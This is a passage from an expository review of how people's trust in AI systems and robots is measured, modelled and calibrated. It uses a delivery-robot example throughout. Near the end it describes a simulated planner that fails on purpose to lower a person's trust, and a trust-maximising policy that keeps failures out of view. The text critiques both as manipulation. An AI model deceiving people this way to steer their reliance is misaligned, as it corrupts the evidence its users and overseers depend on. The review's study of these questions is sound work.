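*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. It defines a person's *reliance level* as the share of disagreements in which she goes with the AI. In the table above, it is 19 out of 28, or 68%. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls this the switch fraction. A person over-relies if her level is above the ideal decision-maker's and under-relies if it is below.

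They then measure how much each kind of error costs. This takes four average payoffs:

- R₀, the *baseline*, from always following the AI or always following the human, whichever is better;
- R, the *benchmark*, from choosing between them as well as possible in each case, given the available information;
- Rᵐ, from choosing as well as possible while relying on the AI exactly as often as the real person does;
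- B, what the real person achieves.

The difference between R and B has two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from relying too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from relying on the wrong occasions.

Guo and colleagues developed their framework for advice, but the same calculation works for choosing whether to supervise the delivery robot. With the costs used earlier, the best fixed policy is never to supervise, so R₀ is −0.58. Supervising only the blocked crossings gives the benchmark R of −0.28. The table shows four operators.

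| What the operator supervises | Crossings left unsupervised | Cost per crossing | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked crossings only | 90% | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 100% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Blocked crossings and one in nine clear ones | 80% | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0 |
| One crossing in ten, at random | 90% | 0.62 | 0 | 1.14 |

The operator who supervises at random relies on the robot exactly as often as she should, but she does worse than someone who never supervises. Counting only unsupervised crossings would not reveal the problem. She needs to learn that crossings with blocked views are the dangerous ones, so telling her the robot's average success rate would not help.

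Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed data from real people. Gagan Bansal (not the Bansal who developed CuSTOM) and colleagues had asked participants to answer questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because they made people over-rely on the AI. In the reanalysis, participants did rely on it more than the ideal decision-maker would, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their losses came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept.

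The framework can also show that an experiment was unsuitable for its purpose. In a study by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the AI was consistently better at this. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little by consulting the human as well as the AI. The participants therefore had almost no chance to outperform the AI, however well they used it.

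The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case in an experiment is different, because the data then contain only one outcome per case. An "ideal" decision-maker fitted to these data in effect knows in advance who will be right. In the robot example, this decision-maker would supervise only the 2.9% of crossings that were about to go wrong, and its average loss would be 0.03 per crossing instead of 0.28. Against this benchmark, even the operator who supervises exactly the blocked crossings would have a discrimination loss of about 0.33, for not foreseeing outcomes that nobody could have predicted.

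Guo and colleagues used this optimistic benchmark for their main results. They also calculated a cautious benchmark by grouping similar cases, and report that it supported the same conclusions. The exact size of the discrimination loss is uncertain because part of it may be due to chance.

Newer experiments show why the distinction is useful. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no evidence that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect. When the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people accept more of its advice can raise the overall rate, even if they understand the AI no better.

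### Trust or outcomes as the target

Some researchers conclude that it would be better to measure only what people do, and not their trust. Raees and Papangelis argue that trust measures do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. A person may trust a system highly without assessing its advice. If the system is accurate, people who simply comply with it will also get good results, even though they could not recognise a mistake.

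There is fairly good evidence of a gap between attitudes and behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's self-reported reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so self-reported reliance accounted for only 18% of the variation in their behaviour. Some of the remaining variation will be due to error in the questionnaire, so the true relationship is probably stronger.

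The gap remains when people are asked for probabilities instead of ratings. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked people to estimate the chance that a defendant would be arrested again and to predict yes or no. No fixed rule connected the two answers. Guo and colleagues report that people performed better when they gave probabilities than when they made yes-or-no decisions. An operator could therefore learn that the robot succeeds at 80% of blocked crossings and still fail to supervise those crossings.

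The company might also be able to improve outcomes without changing anyone's trust. If the robot could detect that its view was blocked, the company could make it stop at every such junction until a supervisor was watching. If operators left the other crossings alone, the average cost would then be 0.28 per crossing, whatever they believed about the blocked ones. For a fixed task with known costs, this is probably easier than correcting every operator's beliefs.

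Trust is worth measuring because a person can make the right decisions with the wrong beliefs, and those beliefs can lead to wrong decisions when costs change. An operator might expect 96% of clear-view crossings and 50% of blocked ones to go well, when the robot actually succeeds at 80% of the blocked ones. She supervises exactly the right crossings, so she scores perfectly on any measure of outcomes, even though she undertrusts the robot by 30 points when the view is blocked. If she then takes on more robots and the cost of supervising a crossing rises from 1 to 5, the threshold falls to 75%. She should now leave the robot alone even at blocked crossings, but she keeps supervising them because she expects only 50% to go well. A measure of her beliefs would have revealed the problem before the costs changed.

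Measuring outcomes also requires deciding whose estimate of harm to use. The operator may put the harm of a zone entry at 20, but a pedestrian might put it at 200. The pedestrian's figure would raise the threshold to 99.5%, and the operator should then supervise every crossing, including those with a clear view. Her reliance on the robot at open junctions is appropriate by her own figure but excessive by the pedestrian's. The choice of figure does not affect whether she overtrusts the robot, because her expectation and the success rate stay the same.

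Researchers who measure both can also see what kind of help a person needs. If the operator leaves blocked crossings unsupervised because she expects 97% of them to go well, she needs better information about the robot. If she expects 80% and still leaves them unsupervised, the cause may be her workload or a camera view that takes too long to open, and more information will not help. A pedestrian does not supervise the robot. Researchers could watch how close she walks to it, but to tell whether she is confident or just in a hurry, they would have to ask her what she thinks it will do.

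## How trust changes with experience

The operator's estimate of 88% for blocked-view crossings can change with each crossing she watches. More experience might bring it closer to the true 80%, depending on which crossings she sees and how much weight she gives to each.

### Gains, losses and repair

Experiments often find that trust falls faster than it rises. Liebherr and colleagues describe research in which people's trust dropped more when a system's reliability declined than it grew when reliability improved by a similar amount.

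*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured trust during two construction tasks. Participants who had only read about the robot gave it an average trust score of 65.3. The score rose to 76.5 when the robot delivered materials and displayed a happy face, then fell to 57.0 when it failed. An apology with a sad face raised the score to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. In the second task, the apology recovered 38% of the loss, and the final score was 61.0.

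Trust fell more after the first failure (19.5 points) than it rose after the success (11.2). But trust was already high before the failure, so it had further to fall. These scores also don't show how much trust would have returned without an apology.

The evidence that explanations repair trust is weaker than it first looks. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), trust fell from 70.6 to 64.2 when the robot gave no explanation, which was just statistically significant (p = 0.047). Trust also fell when the robot gave an explanation, but not significantly (p = 0.09). The paper takes this as a sign that explaining helps, but two results on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold don't establish that the two groups differed. After the robot let them down, people with more negative attitudes to robots reported lower trust (correlation −0.38), although there was no significant correlation beforehand.

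The size and type of the error also matter. Liebherr and colleagues report that people may trust a system more after it recovers from a minor, brief lapse, but not after a serious one. They also cite evidence that false alarms reduce trust more than misses. For the delivery robot, a false alarm is a stop when nobody is there, and a miss is a failure to detect someone. If its operators react the same way, adjusting the robot to stop more readily could make it safer but lower their trust in it. False alarms may reduce trust more because an operator notices every unnecessary stop, but notices a miss only if she sees the person the robot overlooked.

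### Early and late failures

Munjal Desai and colleagues found that early failures led to much lower trust than later ones. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, similarly report that early successes raised trust more than later ones. They connect this with the *primacy effect*, a tendency to give more credit to someone who succeeds early.

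Dekarske and colleagues suggest that the opposite, a recency bias, may have affected the 80 people in their online search task. Participants worked with three agents that reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the objects they found. The findings may not conflict, because a person who keeps switching between agents may have more reason to rely on recent evidence than someone who works with one robot throughout. Dekarske and colleagues also note disagreement over whether better performance raises trust at all when interactions become more complex.

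### Counting successes and failures

One simple model treats trust as an estimate that a person updates by counting. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent it with a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, determine the distribution, and its mean is the predicted trust:

trust = α ÷ (α + β).

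Each success adds a weight wₛ to α, and each failure adds a weight w_f to β. Someone who starts with α = β = 1 considers every success rate equally likely and expects 50%. If both weights are 1, 20 successes and no failures raise her expectation to 21/22, or about 95%.

One more success would raise this person's trust by 0.2 percentage points, whereas a failure would lower it by 4.2. The person gives both outcomes the same weight, but the failure has 21 times the effect because it is much more surprising. Trust that falls faster than it rises is therefore not in itself evidence of bias.

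The model also gives early outcomes larger immediate effects. The first success raises trust by 17 points and the twentieth by 0.2. But after 20 successes and one failure, trust is 21/23 (91%) wherever the failure came in the sequence, although an earlier failure lowers average trust along the way. If early failures reduce people's final trust in a robot more than recent ones do, or less, the model would have to include another mechanism, such as memory that fades.

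Guo and Yang find that most people give failures more weight than successes. In that case, even unlimited experience does not produce calibrated trust. For a system with reliability *r*, trust settles at

r × wₛ ÷ (r × wₛ + (1 − r) × w_f).

Trust settles at the system's success rate, *r*, only if successes and failures have equal weight (or the system always succeeds or always fails). If failures count twice as much as successes, trust settles at 67% for a robot that succeeds 80% of the time, and at 98% for one that succeeds 99% of the time.

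Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who supervised four simulated drones. The drones' threat detection was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The researchers predicted each person's ratings from the other 38 people's data and some of that person's own ratings. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, significantly smaller than with earlier models. Guo and Yang also identified three types of people, whom they call Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers.

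The model has only one pair of counts, so it doesn't distinguish between scenarios. Suppose a new operator watches 20 successful crossings, all with a clear view. The chance of 20 clear views in a row is 12% in everyday use, and much higher if her company trains operators at open junctions. She now expects 95% of crossings to go well. The robot succeeds in 80% of crossings at blocked junctions, so she overtrusts it there by 15 points if she applies the same figure, or undertrusts it by 30 if she keeps separate counts and still expects 50%. In both cases, she needs to see some blocked crossings to correct her estimate.

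### Differences between people

An older kind of model calculates trust from its previous value and the system's latest performance. In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray fitted one to data from people who ran a simulated pasteurisation plant in which a pump sometimes failed. Many such models are linear, so good performance raises trust by as much as equally bad performance lowers it.

Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, let the response differ. In their switched linear model, trust at the next moment is

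a × trust + b × performance + c,

with one set of coefficients for good performance and another for poor. (Other rules keep trust between 0% and 100%.) They recruited 51 people to supervise a simulated team of robots searching for 30 survivors. Participants reported increases or decreases in trust as they worked. Performance was the recent rate of finding survivors compared with the longer-term rate, so it was negative when the search slowed down.

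The researchers sorted people into three groups according to *a*, the share of existing trust that carries over to the next moment. A lower *a* means trust moves away from its previous level more quickly.

| Group | Share of people | *a* when performance is poor / good | *b* when performance is poor / good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59.2% | 0.998 / 0.997 | 24.2 / 8.9 |
| Pessimistic | 32.6% | 0.988 / 0.997 | −2.7 / −4.8 |
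| Optimistic | 8.2% | 0.996 / 0.971 | 202 / 114 |

The first group also reacted more strongly to poor performance than to good. Its *a* is about the same for both, but its *b* is 2.7 times as large for poor performance. Williams and colleagues describe the pessimistic group as quick to lose trust and slow to gain it. However, its negative *b*, taken literally, means that finding survivors faster than usual lowered trust, so the label needs some caution. The percentages fit 29, 16 and 4 people, which add up to 49 rather than 51, and four people are very few to define a type from.

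The groups were still useful for prediction. On data from a second session, each group's model had a smaller worst-case error than a single model for everyone. For the pessimists and optimists, the group model even had a smaller worst-case error than the models fitted to individuals, probably because some people responded differently in the second session. A system may therefore only need to work out which group a new operator belongs to, without asking her for many ratings.

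### Inferring trust from interventions

A system can also estimate trust without asking for ratings. Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek's OPTIMo (2015) treats trust as a hidden quantity and infers it from the robot's performance and the person's behaviour, including interventions. In *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026) classify OPTIMo as a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that updates probabilities as events unfold.

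A simplified version of OPTIMo for the delivery robot has two levels of trust. Suppose an operator with high trust takes over at 10% of blocked crossings and one with low trust at 60%. Suppose also that the two levels are equally likely at first. If an operator leaves the robot alone at three blocked crossings, the probability that she has high trust rises to 92%. If she takes over at the fourth, it falls to 65%. OPTIMo also allows trust itself to change in response to the robot's successes and failures.

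Workload can distort these estimates and other behavioural measures. If a busy operator takes over at 5% of crossings regardless of how much she trusts the robot, the probability should stay at 50% after three crossings without a takeover, but a model that ignores her workload would still put it at 92%.

Chen and colleagues use a similar estimate to choose a robot's actions. Their planner is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which part of the state is hidden, here the person's trust. The robot clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table, and a person can step in and move any object herself. The team earns 1 point for each bottle the robot clears, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. It loses 4 points if the robot drops the can and 9 if it drops the glass. The team earns nothing for an object the person moves.

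A planner that ignored trust started with the glass because it was worth the most, and people often intervened. The trust-aware planner started with the bottles and left the glass until last. Among 201 people who watched videos online, this order reduced interventions by 54% for the can and 31% for the glass. With a real robot and 20 people, the reductions were 100% and 71%. Teams with the trust-aware planner also scored significantly higher in both experiments.

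However, average trust over the task did not differ significantly between the two planners. The benefit seems to have come from attempting the glass after trust had grown, rather than from building more trust overall. The robot also never failed in these experiments, so more trust was always better calibrated.

Chen and colleagues' data also suggest how undertrust can persist. When people intervened, their trust stayed the same or fell slightly. An operator who takes over at every blocked junction never sees how the robot would have handled it, so she has little reason to trust the robot more.

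*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) combines a hidden trust state with requirements in temporal logic, so engineers can state both what the robot must achieve and how its behaviour affects trust.

### A logic of trust

*Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) describes trust and system behaviour in a single formal model. Its logic, PRTL*, extends probabilistic temporal logic with statements about what people and machines believe, want and intend. The model is a game whose outcome depends on chance and the actions of several agents. Each agent sees only part of what happens and uses what it sees to update its beliefs about the others.

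The logic distinguishes two kinds of trust. *Competence trust* concerns what the other agent could achieve under the most favourable intention open to it. *Disposition trust* concerns what the other agent is willing to do, assuming the least favourable intention it might actually adopt. Both are averages over the situations the trusting agent considers possible, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is.

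Huang and colleagues give the example of an investment game in which Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If she invests with him, he can turn the 15 dollars into 40, then either split the money equally with her or keep it all. Alice can be certain that Bob is able to share, so her competence trust is 100%. If he might intend to keep the money, her disposition trust is zero.

For the delivery robot, an "intention" could be an operating mode. Suppose the operator's 88% is for a cautious mode. In a hurried mode, she thinks 93% of blocked crossings would go well if the robot can detect people behind vans and 61% if it can't. She still considers these two possibilities equally likely, so her average for the hurried mode is 77%. Her competence trust is the cautious mode's 88%, and her disposition trust is the hurried mode's 77%.

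Engineers could also write a requirement about overtrust itself:

G (P<0.95 [safe] → ¬DT≥0.95 [safe]).

Here *safe* means that the next crossing goes well, and DT is the operator's disposition trust. The formula requires that whenever the robot's true chance of crossing safely is below 95%, her trust is also below 95%. Checking it would need a model of how she forms beliefs as well as a model of the robot.

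Disposition trust is awkward for calibration because it depends on which intentions the other agent might really adopt, and the trusting agent usually can't observe these. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe an alternative based on what the trusting agent expects. This suits calibration better because it allows for the operator being wrong about which modes the robot uses.

The logic also has serious computational limits. Beliefs can depend on everything that has happened so far, so there may be infinitely many situations to check. Huang and colleagues prove that the general problem is undecidable, so no program can answer every such question correctly. If formulas cover only a limited number of future steps, a program can always find the answer, but the time it takes may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. One narrow version can be solved in polynomial time, which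 is usually manageable, but it covers only complete certainty and only facts that stay true once they become true. It therefore excludes the 95% requirement above.

Huang and colleagues had not built a program to check these formulas when they published the paper. They suggest adding memory decay, because people tend to remember recent events better. Discarding sufficiently old memories would also make the problem decidable.

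### Rare failures

Experience is least helpful when failures are rare. If a system fails once in 1,000 uses, the chance of seeing no failure in 500 uses is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%. About 30% of users would see exactly one failure and 9% would see more. A user who judged only by her own record would conclude either that the system never fails or that it fails at least twice as often as it really does.

A perfect record over 500 uses also does little to distinguish a safe system from a much safer one. If a system fails once in 10,000 uses, 95% of people would see no failure in 500 uses, compared with 61% if it fails once in 1,000. A perfect record is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely with the safer system.

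These errors are tiny in percentage points, but they can matter when a failure is very harmful. Suppose a failure is 1,500 times as bad as having to make a check that would prevent it. If the system fails once in 1,000 uses, the operator should check every time. But if 500 good outcomes have convinced her that the system never fails, she will stop checking.

Colleagues' experience could help an operator estimate how often a system fails. Suppose it fails about once in 1,000 uses. If 100 operators each used it 500 times, they would expect about 50 failures between them, which is enough to estimate the rate even though most of them would have seen none. The company has to collect the operators' records and tell them what the records show.

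### Steering trust

Vinanzi and colleagues reviewed 101 papers on computational models of trust in robotics. They note that models of people's trust have seldom influenced how a robot behaves, but that this is beginning to change. Williams and colleagues plan a system that would guide a supervisor's trust towards "an appropriate equilibrium".

Chen and colleagues' planner can lower a person's trust as well as raise it. In simulation, they gave the robot a 90% chance of dropping the wine glass. Letting it try was then worth −7.8 points on average, compared with 0 if the person intervened. They also allowed the robot to fail on purpose and reduced the reward for a bottle to 0.3. Under the resulting policy, the robot began with the can to find out how much the person trusted it. If she didn't intervene, it deliberately failed with the bottles to make her more likely to step in when it reached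 for the glass. Chen and colleagues didn't test this policy on people in the study; in their experiments on the planner with participants, the robot always succeeded.

One can object that this is manipulation, because the robot is good at moving bottles and gives the person false evidence that it isn't. Her trust becomes more accurate for the glass only because it becomes less accurate for the bottles. The method also depends on her not realising that she is being deceived. Chen and colleagues assume that people won't expect deliberate deception from the robot, but anyone who discovered it would have reason to doubt the robot's other failures and successes too.

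One defence of the planner is that the robot and the person share the same goal, and the staged failures help them avoid a serious accident. Chen and colleagues point out that their robotic arm couldn't speak, so it had no direct way to warn anyone. Every robot also affects trust by what it does, whether or not its designers intended this. For example, the arm has to pick up some object first, and which one it picks affects the person's trust.

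This defence works well for choosing the order of tasks. Starting with the bottles gives people true evidence about the robot, although it would mislead them if they concluded that the robot could also handle a glass when it couldn't. The defence is much weaker for staged failures, because a robot that can display or speak a warning could honestly warn people instead. In *Getting to Know One Another* (2020), a planner that helped people and robots form accurate beliefs about each other's intentions and capabilities improved both team performance and trust.

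A planner's results depend on its goal as well as its methods. Chen and colleagues also simulated a policy that maximised trust instead of the team's score. Under this policy, the robot reached for the glass first, when people were most likely to intervene and so least likely to see the robot drop it. The average score was −1.65, compared with −1.36 for the policy with deliberate failures. A company that wanted its operators to intervene less could build the same goal into a delivery robot, and the operators would see fewer of the failures they needed to know about.

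## Showing people what a system will do

An operator who watches a delivery robot attempt one blocked crossing per shift will wait five shifts, on average, to see it fail. Her company already has 20 such failures in its log and could show her some on her first day. The company could also give her the success rates, explain how the robot decides when to move, or have it warn her before a risky crossing.

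Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, call all of these *algorithmic assurances*, meaning any property or behaviour of an artificially intelligent agent that raises or lowers a user's trust. Their survey covers "soft" assurances, which aim to affect what users believe and do. Engineers use "hard" assurances to certify that a system meets its specification. A probability computed from a learned model can serve as either. For example, Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, notes that a system could tell its operator a plan's chance of success.

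The 2018 survey sorts assurances into seven classes by how much they affect the way the agent works. At one end, *integral* assurances change the agent's core functions. For example, a robot might slow down at blocked corners partly so that people can see it being careful. At the other end, *supplemental* assurances, such as a success rate shown on a screen, don't change the agent's performance. Israelsen and Ahmed also distinguish "telling", which treats all users alike, from "tutoring", which adapts to each user.

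Designers should not aim at trust alone, because raising it may not change how people use a system. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues found that feedback about a system's performance tended to raise people's self-reported trust, but their behaviour did not change to match. Researchers therefore have to check separately whether an aid helps people predict the system, trust it accurately and rely on it at the right moments.

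### Clips of important moments

A policy summary is a short selection of episodes that shows how an agent behaves. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select moments at which the agent's choice matters most. Their algorithm uses *action values*, or Q-values, which are the agent's own estimates of the future reward it will get after each possible action. The importance of a state *s* is the gap between the best and worst action values:

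I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), over all actions a.

Suppose the delivery robot has someone in view, and values stopping at 1 and going at −10. The importance of that state is 11. On an empty path, stopping only wastes a second, so the importance is close to zero.

HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent in simulation and keeps a fixed number of clips, five in the experiments. When the agent reaches a state more important than the least important one in the summary, a clip of the new state replaces the clip of the old one. Each clip includes the moments before and after the state, so viewers can see what led to the decision. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state only with the most similar one already in the summary, which prevents the summary from filling up with clips of the same event.

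Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three Ms. Pac-Man agents trained for different lengths of time. Participants watched clips of two agents and chose one to play on their behalf, earning 10 cents for each correct choice. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips. They were 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the agent's play, where the best agent took risks that made it look reckless. In the second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved on HIGHLIGHTS for the two agents hardest to tell apart.

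People's confidence did not follow their accuracy. For one pair of agents in the first experiment, they chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident in their choice. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

Participants only judged which of two agents was better, so these results don't show whether anyone overtrusted the agent they chose. Amir and Amir did not ask participants to predict what an agent would do next, though they suggest this for future work.

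Later papers point to weaknesses in how HIGHLIGHTS selects clips. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) says the clips represent an agent's best performance, and proposes additional criteria so that people also learn the agent's limitations. According to *I Don't Think So* (2021), two agents that act alike in their most important states may have much the same summaries even if they differ greatly in overall ability. *From Actions to Words* (2025) develops text summaries and uses HIGHLIGHTS clips as the baseline in its user study.

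### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, use a similar idea but compare the best action with the *average* one. (This is a different Huang from the one who worked on the logic of trust.) A state is critical if

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t,

where *t* is a chosen threshold.

The two measures can rank states differently when an agent has more than two actions. Suppose that in one state three actions are worth 10 and the fourth −90, and that in another state only one action is worth 10 and the other three −90. HIGHLIGHTS gives both states an importance of 100. The critical-state measure gives the first state 25 and the second 75, because an agent acting at random would usually do well in the first and badly in the second. With only two actions, such as the delivery robot's "stop" and "go", the critical-state measure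 is always half the HIGHLIGHTS measure, so both rank states in the same order.

Huang and colleagues also offer a definition that needs no action values, in which a state is critical if the agent strongly prefers a few actions there. This definition works only if training has encouraged the agent to act at random wherever its choice makes little difference.

Users can look for three kinds of error in these states. The agent may take the wrong action, treat a harmless situation as critical, or fail to treat a dangerous one as critical. A user who finds an error can refuse to use the agent, or use it and be ready to take over.

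In a first experiment with 72 people, one group learned only that an agent playing the video game Pong "wins in 95% of cases". The other five groups saw sets of critical states that the researchers had put together, and four of these sets had a flaw. Only the set with a wrong action significantly lowered people's stated trust compared with a correct set; the other flaws, including a missing critical state, did not. Even among people who saw a correct set, almost half said they would take over in a critical situation like one they had just seen the agent handle well.

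The second experiment used two real policies for driving on a simulated highway, one of which had trained for longer and could handle more situations. Sixty people saw either ten critical states from each policy, a one-minute recording, or randomly chosen states. Those who saw the critical states said they would take over significantly more often from the worse policy, but the other two groups did not. Those who saw the critical states also tended to say they trusted the worse policy less, but this difference was not significant.

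People who saw critical states were also less willing to take over from either policy. That could be an improvement for the better policy but a mistake for the worse one, which failed in some simple traffic situations. Participants only said what they would do, without actually driving.

### Dangers the system does not recognise

Both methods depend on the agent's own judgement of which states matter. When a van hides a pedestrian, the delivery robot's sensor reports "clear", and the robot assigns its actions the same values as it would at an empty junction, so neither method would select that moment for a summary. Amir and Amir acknowledge that poor agents may not recognise important states, and suggest combining the judgements of several agents. Huang and colleagues expect the user to notice that a critical state is missing, and admit that this is demanding. Their Pong experiment suggests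 that people often don't react to such omissions.

A learned model could rank moments independently of the robot's own values, if it records whether the view was blocked. If supervision always prevents a zone entry, leaving the robot unsupervised lowers the chance of a good crossing from 100% to 99% when the view is clear and to 80% when it is blocked. Engineers who ranked moments by this difference would show blocked junctions first. None of these experiments tested such a ranking.

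### Explaining only the differences

Someone with a slightly wrong mental model may need very little information. Tathagata Chakraborti, Sarath Sreedharan and colleagues proposed *model reconciliation* in 2017. In this method, the system compares its own model with the user's and explains only the differences that make its behaviour look wrong to her.

Ana, who thinks the robot moves at the first clear reading, needs to know that it waits a little longer after someone has passed. Ben, who thinks it stays stopped until someone releases it, needs to know that it starts again by itself. Neither has to learn the robot's full three-state machine. A program that runs a person's model alongside the learned model can find a sequence of inputs for which the two predict different behaviour, and the explanation can start with that sequence.

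In Zahedi and colleagues' framework, an explanation changes the probability the user assigns to each possible model of the system. The operator estimated 88% because she thought the robot might be able to detect people behind vans. If an engineer tells her that it can't, her estimate falls to 77%, the figure in her other model. She now understands the sensor correctly but undertrusts the robot by 3 points, so she needs the success rate as well as the explanation.

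The method requires knowing what each user believes. Ana's message would not help Ben, who already expects the robot to wait. On a public campus, engineers could use a prediction task to find the most common misunderstandings and correct those on a sign. Zahedi and colleagues' experiment changed people's beliefs with videos of a robot at work, so it did not test explanations like Ana's message.

Engineers could also show people a diagram of the state machine. Researchers could test whether non-experts can read one by giving some people the diagram and others a one-sentence description, then asking both groups what the robot will do after particular sequences of readings. The description may be enough for a machine with three states, but not for one with 300.

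### Forecasts from the system itself

A system can also assess its own chances before it starts a task. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, call this *factorized machine self-confidence*, because it splits the assessment into five factors:

1. *Alignment with user intent:* whether the system has correctly understood what the user wants.
2. *Model and data validity:* whether its model matches what it observes.
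3. *Solver quality:* whether its method of choosing actions, usually an approximation, is good enough for the task.
4. *Expected outcome:* whether its plan is likely to lead to acceptable results.
5. *Past experience:* what its record on similar tasks suggests.

An evaluator, such as the user or a company, sets the standard for each factor. An earlier paper, *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018), compares the factors to the checks an expert designer would make.

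Separating the factors is useful because a system can be confident for bad reasons. For example, the merged model gives every junction a success rate of 97%, so it would forecast a good outcome even at a blocked one. The second factor should reveal this problem, because crossings on the northern route fail far more often than the model predicts. However, Israelsen and colleagues have worked out detailed calculations only for solver quality and expected outcome, and they describe the other three factors as harder to compute.

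*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested a robot's forecasts of task outcomes with 155 people online. Participants guided a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters and could drive it themselves, let it drive or abort the mission. In some tasks the robot first reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good".

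To produce the report, the robot simulated the task 100 times. It then compared the rewards above a minimum set in advance with those below it, weighting each by its probability. If a good crossing is worth 1 to the delivery robot's operator, a zone entry −10, and the minimum is 0, the comparison is 0.99 to 0.10 with a clear view and 0.80 to 2.00 with a blocked one. The ratios are 9.9 and 0.4, so the robot would report high confidence in the first case and low confidence in the second. (The printed formula for turning the ratio into a score covers only half of the scale, so it probably contains a misprint.)

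Missions failed significantly less often with accurate reports than with none. Participants also aborted more missions, which may have been sensible. They lost all 5 of a mission's bonus points if it failed and 3 if they aborted it, so aborting was the better choice whenever the chance of success was below 40%, ignoring any drawback of driving by hand.

Accurate reports hardly changed people's stated trust. Their ratings of the robot's capability and reliability rose slightly, but not significantly (p = 0.06 and 0.25), whereas both rose a great deal when the robot drove better. A researcher using only the questionnaire might have concluded that the reports had no effect.

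Some participants received random reports, but Conlon and colleagues left them out of the main comparison. Any report, accurate or not, may therefore have made people more careful. Comparing accurate reports with random ones would show whether the content mattered.

### Cues that respond to behaviour

Most aids give everyone the same information all the time. In 2020, Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada tested cues that appear only when a person seems to rely on a system too much or too little. Participants worked with an automated pothole detector and saw a cue if they relied on it when its current accuracy was low, or did not rely on it when its accuracy was high. Wischnewski and colleagues report that these participants performed better than others who saw the system's performance continuously.

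For the delivery robot, suppose again that a zone entry costs 20 and supervision costs 1, so supervision is worthwhile when the success rate is below 95%. In a shift of ten crossings, an operator who never supervises would see one cue, at the blocked junction. An operator who always supervises would see nine, and one who supervises only at the blocked junction would see none. A permanent display would show all three the same ten messages.

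The system has to estimate an operator's trust from her behaviour. If she is busy and leaves a crossing unwatched although she knows the risk, she learns nothing new from the cue, but it may still prompt her to look.

The system also has to estimate its current reliability, and an error could be dangerous. If the robot classifies a blocked view as clear, it won't warn an operator who isn't watching, and it will signal to one who is watching that she doesn't need to. A cautious designer might therefore use only the cues against overtrust until the robot can reliably detect a blocked view.

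### Reliability displays and explanations

The experiments in Wischnewski and colleagues' survey, whose search ended in November 2022, gave mixed results for both kinds of aid. Displays of a system's confidence or current reliability often helped. For example, McGuirl and Sarter found that updated reliability information improved calibration more than a fixed figure did. But Ribeiro and colleagues found that showing people the probabilities behind a program's classifications did not help them judge how trustworthy the program was.

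Siddartha Khastgir and colleagues told people about the capabilities and limits of automated vehicles before they used them. Trust rose in both the more capable and the less capable vehicle, and people had fewer accidents with the less capable one. The higher trust in the less capable vehicle could be well calibrated, because people who know a machine's limits may have good reason to trust it more within them. A single trust score for the whole vehicle can't distinguish trust within those limits from trust beyond them.

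Displays can also be wrong. In one experiment, unreliable cues led to overtrust. In another, by Rechkemmer and colleagues, people soon disregarded a false reliability figure and went by what they saw, but this depends on seeing enough cases. If the company told the operator that 95% of blocked crossings went well when only 80% did, and she watched one per shift, there would be a 33% chance that she saw no failure in the first five shifts.

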